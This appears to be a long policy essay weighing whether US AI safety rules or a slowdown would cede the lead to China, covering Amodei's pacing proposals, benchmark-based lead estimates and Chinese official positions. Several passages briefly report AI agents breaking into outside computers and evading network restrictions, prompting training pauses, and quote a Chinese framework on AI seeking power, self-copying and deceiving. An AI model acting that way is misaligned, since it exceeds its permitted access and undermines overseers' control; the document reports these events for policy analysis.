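Google has shown few signs of slowing down since, releasing four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. This does not strictly contradict Hassabis, because pacing allows progress to continue, but outsiders cannot tell from the releases whether Google is holding anything back.

Trump rejected Amodei's plan, as he did every proposal for a slower pace that month. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected to the plan's reliance on a regulator. He thought Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but said nothing about constraining the officials who would control it, and that the big companies would end up writing the rules in their own favor. Others wanted much stronger restrictions. Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by saying that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control",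 according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, with an exception for safety work.

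If every wait held back progress for its full length, two to six waits would use up a lead of six to 12 months. The actual loss should be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research in the meantime. A defender of the competition argument can still fairly ask how often the wait would recur and how much of the lead each one would take, since both figures are important under Amodei's own rule.

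### Is the danger of a Chinese lead real?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in models, drones, factories or cyber defence without leading in all of them, so he asks which advantage Amodei has in mind and how large it would have to be. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when drones also require minerals, components and factories. Finally, he argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey whoever built them.

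Amodei can answer the charge of contradiction because he describes two separate dangers and assumes that China's AI systems would obey their developers only in the second. First, Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, because they would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Second, if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

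His reply on domination is less complete. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared very powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel laureate in every field. It could speed up science and the economy, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. If AI becomes that powerful, many of the other strengths Bauschard lists may matter less, since the AI could help to build them. But this describes the value of a decisive lead without showing that a country a few months ahead would have one.

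Some evidence supports the claim that Chinese developers are less careful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June 2025 that Chinese models had the same dangers as American ones without the safeguards, and he named DeepSeek (Clark, 2025). In written answers published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), Anthropic said it had asked a DeepSeek model 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and the model refused four. Two Claude models refused 13 and 12.

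That is a real difference, although Anthropic ran the test itself and its own models still answered about half of the questions. Anthropic also found that DeepSeek's models were not capable enough to create materially new dangers to national security. The test concerns misuse rather than loss of control. The worst loss-of-control incident that Amodei describes happened at OpenAI, and he admits to similar, less severe ones at Anthropic. These incidents are hard to reconcile with the claim that American companies are carefully preventing such risks.

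Bauschard's objection therefore weakens the case for Amodei's limit more than the case for pacing itself. Amodei holds that democracies must not slow down so much that China catches up. That makes sense if even a brief Chinese lead would be disastrous. If it would only be bad, slowing down for a month longer than the democracies' lead allows might be worth it if that month prevented a loss of control.

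### How large a lead is enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, visited Washington, where several people told her that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could be more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, no one seemed to have a clear answer. She concluded that in practice the answer was always "the larger, the better". She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

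Some of what Anthropic has published supports her. Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", a standard by which no lead is ever large enough. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic, used nearly the same words to a Senate committee (Chhabra (2025)). Sullivan had also used them in 2022 to explain the new strategy on chips.

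In a paper on what the competition could look like in 2028, however, Anthropic wrote that better-enforced export controls and action on distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it called "enormously advantageous". That happens to match the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment. One could therefore answer Qian that a lead is enough when it covers the time the safety work needs, with some margin for error. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic has said so, and a 12-month lead would leave no margin.

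A better reply for Amodei is that Anthropic slowed down without waiting for a longer lead. In November he announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of his estimate of the American lead over China. Since other American companies kept going, the delay probably shortened that lead by much less than six weeks.

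Trying to widen the lead may also make the third step harder. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), China has voiced concern that the calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to keep it from catching up. The New Indian Express makes a related objection, based on a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The newspaper says the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. Amodei could reply that fewer chips would still slow the sprint, giving the leader more time to persuade the follower of the danger. But he would then need to put as much effort into persuasion as into restricting chips.

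### What the executives stand to gain

Executives who cite China usually have money at stake in what they ask for. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, discusses this side of the race, and its subtitle calls technology actors "power brokers". The companies are well placed for that role because officials depend on them for much of what they know about unreleased models and also buy AI from them.

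The requests closely match the companies' interests. OpenAI cited China when asking for free use of copyrighted works. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, argues that the sales help keep the world on American technology. Anthropic, which buys chips and sells access to its models, wants to keep chips from its Chinese competitors and stop them from copying Claude. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have been on opposite sides over China all year. Both say they want America to win, so that goal cannot explain why their policies differ.

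Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei in particular. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for the whole industry. Karpf agrees that competition for profit makes the dangers worse but does not think the companies should regulate themselves, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic encourages others to race by staying at the front. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

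The claims about China may serve the executives who make them and still be true. Researchers with no stake in Anthropic can check them by putting the same 24 questions to DeepSeek's models or measuring the American lead. An executive's self-interest matters more when outsiders have to take the executive's word, for example on how much a rule would delay the next model or how safe an unreleased model is. The embedded evaluators could help check such claims if they are free to publish what they find.

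The six-week delay is harder to explain by self-interest, because a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to release its next model on time. But the company may have hoped that investors and customers would pay for a reputation for caution.

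## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Whether he is right depends on how large the lead is and how much a given safety rule would shorten it.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Researchers measure the lead in months by finding when an American model first did as well as a given Chinese model. This requires a common scale, such as the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research institute Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as coding and mathematics, into a single score. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

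DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, came out on 1 December with a score of 144.6 from Epoch. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in mid-April, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. But Epoch's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141 to 147 points, so the lag could be anywhere from about five months to almost a year.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and December 2025, and that the gap stayed between four and 14 months. Its newer comparison puts the average at four months since January 2026, but it compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers control access to them. Because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, this is a rough guide to China's position, though it leaves out Chinese companies' closed models.

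In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The tests covered specific hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks, so the results are weak evidence about science or general reasoning. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar result for the later GLM-5.3.

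The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 more broadly and judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older.

The lead looks much smaller as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026.

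| Measurement | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models on many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and the closed frontier, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models in several fields | about 6 months |
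| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | The best American and the best Chinese model | 2.7% |

### Why the percentages are so small

The same gap between American and Chinese models can be several months in time but only a few per cent in score. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was released, it was seven and a half months behind. It scored 9.4 points, or 6%, below the best American model on Epoch's index, Gemini 3 Pro, which had 154 points. That percentage depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would become 17%, but the lag in months would stay the same.

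Stanford's percentage has the same problem. The 2025 edition of its report used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the 2026 figure appears to rest on similar ratings. These work like chess ratings. If one model's rating is *D* points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

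Suppose the American model has 1,500 points and the Chinese one 1,460, a gap of 2.7%. The American model should win about 56% of the votes. But many of the users' questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the votes are a poor guide to which country is ahead on the hardest work. That work, which includes finding unknown weaknesses in software, matters most for security.

The percentage gap also varies widely between tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% a month earlier, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%. Later that autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 on another index, by the research firm Artificial Analysis,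 and the best Chinese model scored 47, a gap of 28%. The firm had recently changed its tests in ways that lowered the Chinese scores somewhat.

The choice of test also affects measured trends. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring models from every period on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is designed for the models of its time. Once two models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the gap between their scores disappears, even if one is far better at harder tasks.

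A lead measured in months is easier to compare with the delay from safety rules, but the estimate depends on the test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can train a model to do well on published questions, perhaps without meaning to. CAISI's private tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro likewise gave worse results than DeepSeek reported, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

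These figures all depend on release dates, and American companies sometimes hold back their best models. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a forecast by the think tank IAPS that China will have a comparable model in February 2027, ten months later. Four to seven months is therefore a cautious estimate of the lead, and it favours those who worry about delay.

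### China's other advantages

Some people accept these measurements and still think China is about to win, because it has advantages that benchmarks do not capture. Qian calls this the "but China" bundle. She divides it into inputs to AI development (talent, electricity and data) and what countries do with finished models (selling them, releasing them openly and spreading them through the economy). For each, she asks whether it would help China overtake the United States during an American slowdown.

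She thinks talent would not help China much. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as the leading American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. But 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. This could matter over a decade, but it could hardly reverse the American lead during a one-year slowdown.

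China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Qian argues more convincingly that power is of little use without advanced chips, which China lacks. Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, so it would become more important if domestic chip production grew quickly. A slowdown of many years would give China time to expand that production.

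China is said to have an advantage in data because of its surveillance system and its many internet users. Qian replies that American and Chinese companies train their models on largely the same internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. Developers also get more of their improvements from later training on specialised tasks. She cites an estimate that this training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. Surveillance footage is not much use for teaching a model to write software, and Chinese companies still buy specialised training data.

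The concern about losing the lead is harder to dismiss when it comes to how finished models are used. The United States is well ahead in sales. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But China leads in open models. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* says that roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are built on Chinese originals. Popular open models bring influence and customers, but Chinese companies could lead in open models whether or not American companies slowed down.

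The spread of AI through the economy is the most serious of the six advantages. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds Beijing more interested in practical uses, such as robots and electric vehicles, than in abstract goals like AGI. If frontier models stopped improving, the country that used existing models best might gain the advantage, and that could be China. Qian regards many of these advantages as unimportant to progress at the frontier. That is a reply to the claim that China would build the better model, but not to the concern that China could gain more from existing models if nobody built better ones.

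A halt to training would not stop American companies from selling and using the models they already have. It might even help them, because chips that are not training a new model can serve customers. Amazon, which rents out computing power, expects to be unable to meet demand this year or next. Running models for millions of users takes a lot of computing power, and RAND notes that China's shortage of it forces Chinese companies into difficult trade-offs.

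### Abiri's case that rules cost little

Gilad Abiri calls the policy of dropping safety rules to stay ahead the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it rests on three false assumptions: that the lead will last, that safety rules seriously slow developers, and that dropping them makes the country safer.

Abiri argues that leads do not last, noting that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent, by Stanford's measure, in the 13 months to early 2025. Stanford's later figure of 2.7 percent suggests that the gap then stopped shrinking, and on Epoch's index Chinese models stayed at least four months behind throughout. China does match each American advance within months, as Abiri says, but the Americans have usually made another by then, so their overall lead has lasted for years. Defenders of the competition argument can say that this is why American companies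 must keep moving.

His evidence on whether rules slow companies down is mostly indirect. He writes that companies find good governance streamlines their work, that clear rules attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges in a note that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. One review he cites finds that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That finding supports the claim that rules need not be ruinous, but it does not show that they speed companies up.

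The comparison with cars is also imperfect. An emissions standard rewards a company for inventing a cleaner engine, which it can then sell, but a safety test for a frontier model may only show the developer that the model is dangerous. Investment also does not always flow towards regulation. American AI companies raised $285.9 billion privately in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed total in China, where developers face stricter rules. Many other things explain that difference, including state funding that the Chinese figure leaves out, but it does not support Abiri's argument.

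Whether dropping safety rules makes the country more secure overall depends on the dangers those rules would prevent. Abiri, for example, wants to keep checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from using an AI model's advice to make a pathogen. DNA manufacturers carry out these checks, so the checks take no time from AI developers and don't reduce the US lead.

### Thierer's case that rules cost a lot

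Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposite case to a House subcommittee in September 2025. Thierer (2025) argued that Europe had devastated its digital economy by regulating first, whereas America tries things first, and warned that American states were importing the European approach. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including about 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He said a patchwork of such laws would amount to "shooting ourselves in the foot" just as the race against China was beginning.

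His strongest point is that a large company can hire lawyers to work out what each state means by "high risk" AI, while a start-up may give up. Several Democratic governors shared his worry about conflicting state laws. One was Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed a state AI law himself.

This is a stronger argument against broad laws on subjects such as hiring than against laws on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups are exempt from them. The burden is also smaller than the number of pending bills suggests, because most bills never become law. Europe had fewer large technology companies than the United States long before it regulated AI, partly because of its smaller capital markets and many languages.

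Thierer would override state rules on frontier models, but he proposed that Congress give CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, more money and authority to oversee the models' safety and security. He thinks federal officials are better suited to this because they have technical expertise and access to classified information. His testimony therefore supports having one regulator instead of many, and a politician who cites China as a reason to have none would need further evidence.

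### What existing rules cost

California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules for the most powerful AI models, but none of them requires a developer to wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. European rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

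Nobody can yet have measured what New York's law costs in practice, and experience with laws elsewhere is brief. Thierer cites two estimates by the policy analyst Will Rinehart of the cost of AI legislation, but both are forecasts from 2025, before SB 53 took effect. A forecast in dollars also does not settle whether the United States would lose its lead to China, because a company can spend millions on reports without delaying its next model if different people write the reports and train the model.

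Indirect evidence counts against the idea that safety laws like California's severely slow developers. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. California's law took effect during that period, and the rate did not visibly change. The law may still have caused a delay of a few weeks, which would be too small to see in this data.

China tried a heavier rule after ChatGPT appeared, requiring approvals that amounted to licences. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that companies held back their models for three to six months in 2023 while they waited for approval, and that this "genuinely slowed things down". The system has since become more like registration. Companies still spend many hours on tests, mostly of political content, but they can generally release their models.

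An American licensing system might cause a similar delay while a new agency hired staff and wrote its procedures. A delay of three to six months could use up most or all of a lead of four to seven months if development stopped too. This supports Altman's objection to prior approval more than it supports objections to audits or published reports.

In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone. The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after less than three weeks. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that some experts thought these restrictions and the late release of an OpenAI model had raised demand for GLM-5.2. Sacks concluded that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down".

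The episode shows that a company can lose customers when they lose access to its model. It is hard to tell how many Anthropic lost because of its shutdown, since GLM-5.2 came out the next day at about a sixth of the price of the leading American models and would have attracted buyers anyway. The restrictions applied to the use of a finished model and did not stop Anthropic from developing the next one, so the episode is better evidence about market share than about the lead in capability.

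### Turning a delay into months of lead

Suppose the law required a 30-day safety test before each release. If the American lead is four to seven months, the first test would reduce the lead in released models to three to six months. Each later test would reduce it by another month only if development stopped during the test.

Imagine a company that finishes a new model every three months, starting in January. The table shows when its models reach the public.

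| | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | January | April | July | October |
| 30-day test, development continues | February | May | August | November |
| 30-day test, development stops | February | June | October | February |

If development continues during each test, every model is one month late. If development stops, the delays add up, and the fourth model is four months late, which is enough to use up a four-month lead. A rule's effect on the lead therefore depends heavily on what the company is allowed to do while it waits. Amodei has proposed that companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. That would reduce the lead more than a test before public release would, because it delays some of the development.

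A pause in training would reduce the lead more. If China continues at its present speed, a two-month pause by all American companies would shrink a four-to-seven-month lead to two to five months. A six-month pause would leave the United States somewhere between one month ahead and two months behind.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, after their agents broke into outside computers. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, for two weeks on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

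Both pauses were partial, and neither kept the company involved from releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later. In late September, after another of its agents got around network restrictions, OpenAI suspended training and most use of its strongest models. It tied the end of that pause to better safeguards instead of a date. This makes sense for safety, but it makes it impossible to calculate in advance how much time the company would lose.

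The summer pauses did not obviously help China. In September, Mozilla put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. That autumn, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and better defences against copying. Those changes may have hidden a small loss from the pauses. Still, the companies lost a few weeks of some kinds of training, while the other measures may have added three months or more to the lead. There are ways to lengthen the lead without giving up safety tests.

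### If AI speeds up AI research

A month of delay may set American developers back further in the future than it does now. At the present pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, they gain a little over one point a month. If AI systems took over much of AI research and tripled that pace, they would gain three and a half points a month. China could then gain much more ground during a one-month test if its own research had sped up as well.

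The same acceleration would turn the remaining lead into a larger advantage in capability. A six-month lead equals seven points at today's pace and 21 at three times the pace. So a leader that enters this period six months ahead could give up a month and still have a larger advantage than it has now. The worst case for the United States would be a delay just before the acceleration that let China's research speed up first.

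Epoch's index has so far followed a straight line, with no sign of such an acceleration. Amodei thinks one has begun, and he may have seen it in unreleased models that the index does not cover. If he is right, delay would reduce the US lead most in the same period when developers have the least time to notice that a system is misbehaving, so safety tests would become more useful as the delays they cause became more harmful.

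### If the follower copies the leader

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger one's answers, could narrow the US lead even without safety rules. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that China's shortage of computing power should put it about 13 months behind the United States, but it is only about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says distillation has closed roughly half of the expected gap, which would account for the difference. These figures are uncertain, because several Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to copying, and the American companies that accuse them have a commercial interest in stopping the practice.

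If the estimate is roughly right, slowing American AI development would eventually slow Chinese development too. Once American companies stopped training models, Chinese developers would still have about six months of American progress to copy through distillation, so they could continue at full speed until they had nearly caught up. After that, they would have no better model to distill and would have to rely on their own chips and ideas to advance.

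A 30-day wait for testing before release has a different effect, because it also delays Chinese developers' copying by up to 30 days. They cannot query a model until the public can use it. The American company therefore loses less than 30 days of its lead.

Blocking distillation would give the United States more room to slow down than relying on this effect would. If the lead grew to 13 months, the United States could pause for six months and still be seven months ahead, even if Chinese companies kept up their pace. With today's lead of about six and a half months, the same pause would leave it about two weeks ahead.

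## Is China racing, and would it hold back if the United States did?

The competition argument relies on the premise that China will not hold back. People who defend this premise often treat three separate claims as one: that China wants to lead the world in AI, that it is racing to build AGI or superintelligence, and that it would exploit an American slowdown. Each could be true without the others. For example, China might be interested only in factory robots and still overtake the United States if the United States stopped training models. Or it might be racing to build AGI but agree to stop if the United States did.

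### The ambition to lead

China wants to lead in AI. In its 2017 plan, the State Council set targets for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Officials still talk this way. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried in Mint (2026).

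Much of the Chinese government's effort goes into using AI rather than reaching AGI. In August 2025 the State Council set targets under its "AI+" policy for more than 70% of the potential market to be using AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without building anything close to AGI.

Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for computing over three years. Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion that year alone, mostly on AI. But low spending does not prove a lack of ambition. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

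### Who is racing to AGI?

Some Chinese companies are openly pursuing AGI. Liang has long said that AGI is DeepSeek's goal. Amadori and colleagues cite a 2025 Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's primary objective. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend two years working on AI systems that can improve themselves. Amodei called for a slower pace because of this kind of self-improvement.

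Tang also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI systems reach their decisions. That would be an enormous sum for a Chinese AI company, given how little these companies earn. Until Z.AI spends the money, the promise is weak evidence of caution.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence does not support the view that the Chinese state is racing too. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials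 do and can gain from policies meant to beat China.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He calls it a fiction that Beijing is already racing to gain a permanent advantage through AI. He does not deny that the two countries compete over chips and models, and he thinks it plausible that AI will one day let the leader make its advantage permanent.

The story may be true even though it began in the United States, so it has to be judged by what China does. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, which would be strange for the government to allow if it expected those models to bring world domination.

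People who think China is racing can reply that it is going as fast as its chips allow. A government that wanted AGI but lacked computing power might act much as Beijing does now, paying for a domestic chip industry, using open models to win users abroad, and letting its companies learn what they can from American models. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected China to be "a formidable adversary" if and when it mobilised for AGI. Beijing has already shown that it can react quickly. After Anthropic released Mythos, officials pushed Chinese companies to match the model's ability to find security flaws, and in August 2026 Z.AI said it had done so.

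Beijing's handling of Nvidia's chips is probably the best evidence that the Chinese state isn't sprinting to AGI. A government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power within two or three years would want every good chip it could get. But Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chips Trump had agreed to sell. In November Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

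China is giving up computing power now to depend less on the United States later. That makes sense because its leaders expect the contest to last for decades. Chinese companies seem to be in more of a hurry, since some have rented restricted chips through data centres abroad. On the public evidence, several companies are racing to AGI while the state is preparing for a long industrial rivalry.

This could change. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. That would be a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind.

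### What Beijing says about losing control

Chinese regulators have described the risk of losing control of AI more plainly than most American officials. In the 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, China's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources on its own, copy itself and become self-aware. The regulator said AI could then seek power and pose "risks of competing with humanity for control". In the next edition, published on 14 September 2026, it added that AI was getting better at deception and at acting on people's behalf.

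The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it does not necessarily break the law. But the regulator wrote it largely for Chinese developers, so it is better evidence of official concern than a speech to foreigners.

Xi Jinping also said that people must keep control of AI at all times, Mint reports, in a speech at a national AI conference in July 2026. He then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", a criticism of American chip controls. Xi evidently sees safety and access to technology as linked. He repeated the point about human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

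China also has binding AI rules, but they mostly address risks other than catastrophic ones. The 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to respect "core socialist values" and to submit certain services offered to the public for a security assessment. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a self-improving system for its own use without triggering these measures, even though a loss of control might begin with such a system.

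Even so, the measures are evidence that Beijing will sometimes give up speed. In 2023 it made Chinese companies wait months for approval to preserve political control, even though they were already behind. It might accept another delay if it became equally worried about losing control of AI.

China does not seem very worried about catastrophic risk from AI yet. In his September article, Chen Yixin listed threats to Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military, and was especially concerned about foreign adversaries exploiting AI. If the main danger is other countries' AI, the natural response is to build more of it at home. Schmidt and Work drew much the same conclusion for the United States in 2021.

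Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Journal that an existential threat seemed distant because they were still months or more behind the Americans. Zilan Qian suggested that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because their models are more advanced. If she is right, Chinese developers may become more worried as their models improve.

### The competition argument in China

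On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Journal reported that the ministry saw American calls for a slowdown as part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival.

This is weaker evidence of China's intentions than it may seem. In the remarks quoted by Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, Guo did not call the danger of AI imaginary. He was also responding to a plan that would slow American companies by no more than their lead over China while tightening the limits on China's chips. Few governments would welcome such a plan from a rival, so we can infer little from his answer about how Beijing would respond to an offer to slow down equally.

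Commentators in Chinese state media went further and made the competition argument in reverse. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Global Times that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, dismissed the warnings of runaway AI as a story technology companies tell to protect their investments. David Sacks similarly complained that Amodei wanted rules to protect established companies.

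Xin Qiang of Fudan University objected more carefully. He said in Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages", and he worried that American efforts to contain China were pushing safety aside.

These commentators don't speak for the government, but their reasoning closely matches the American argument: the rival will not hold back, restraint would leave one's own country behind, and the rival's dominance would be dangerous. American officials justify racing by pointing to China, and Global Times quoted Johnson and Bessent as proof that the United States would keep going. Ma's claim was too sweeping, though, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training and Anthropic later delayed its next model.

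None of this suggests that China would stop because the United States did. Its companies want to catch up, and Ma predicted that the United States would not constrain China's progress. If the United States slowed down, Chinese companies would most likely carry on. Speeding up would be harder, because they are short of chips and would have fewer new American advances to copy. Whether China would join a slowdown that bound both countries is a separate question.

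### Two games

The answer depends partly on how much each government thinks it would lose by racing. The numbers in the tables below are illustrative payoffs to the United States. China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to present the case for racing, racing is best whatever the other country does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
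|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 4 | 2 |

Suppose that racing endangers everyone. If one country races, the expected harm to each country is 2 points, and if both race it is 3. Subtracting this harm from the payoffs in the first table produces an assurance game, in which each country does best to hold back if the other does too.

| Assurance game | China holds back | China races |
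|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 | −2 |
| **United States races** | 2 | −1 |

The United States now does best by matching whatever China does. The two countries could therefore settle into joint restraint or a race, and in either case neither would gain by changing course alone.

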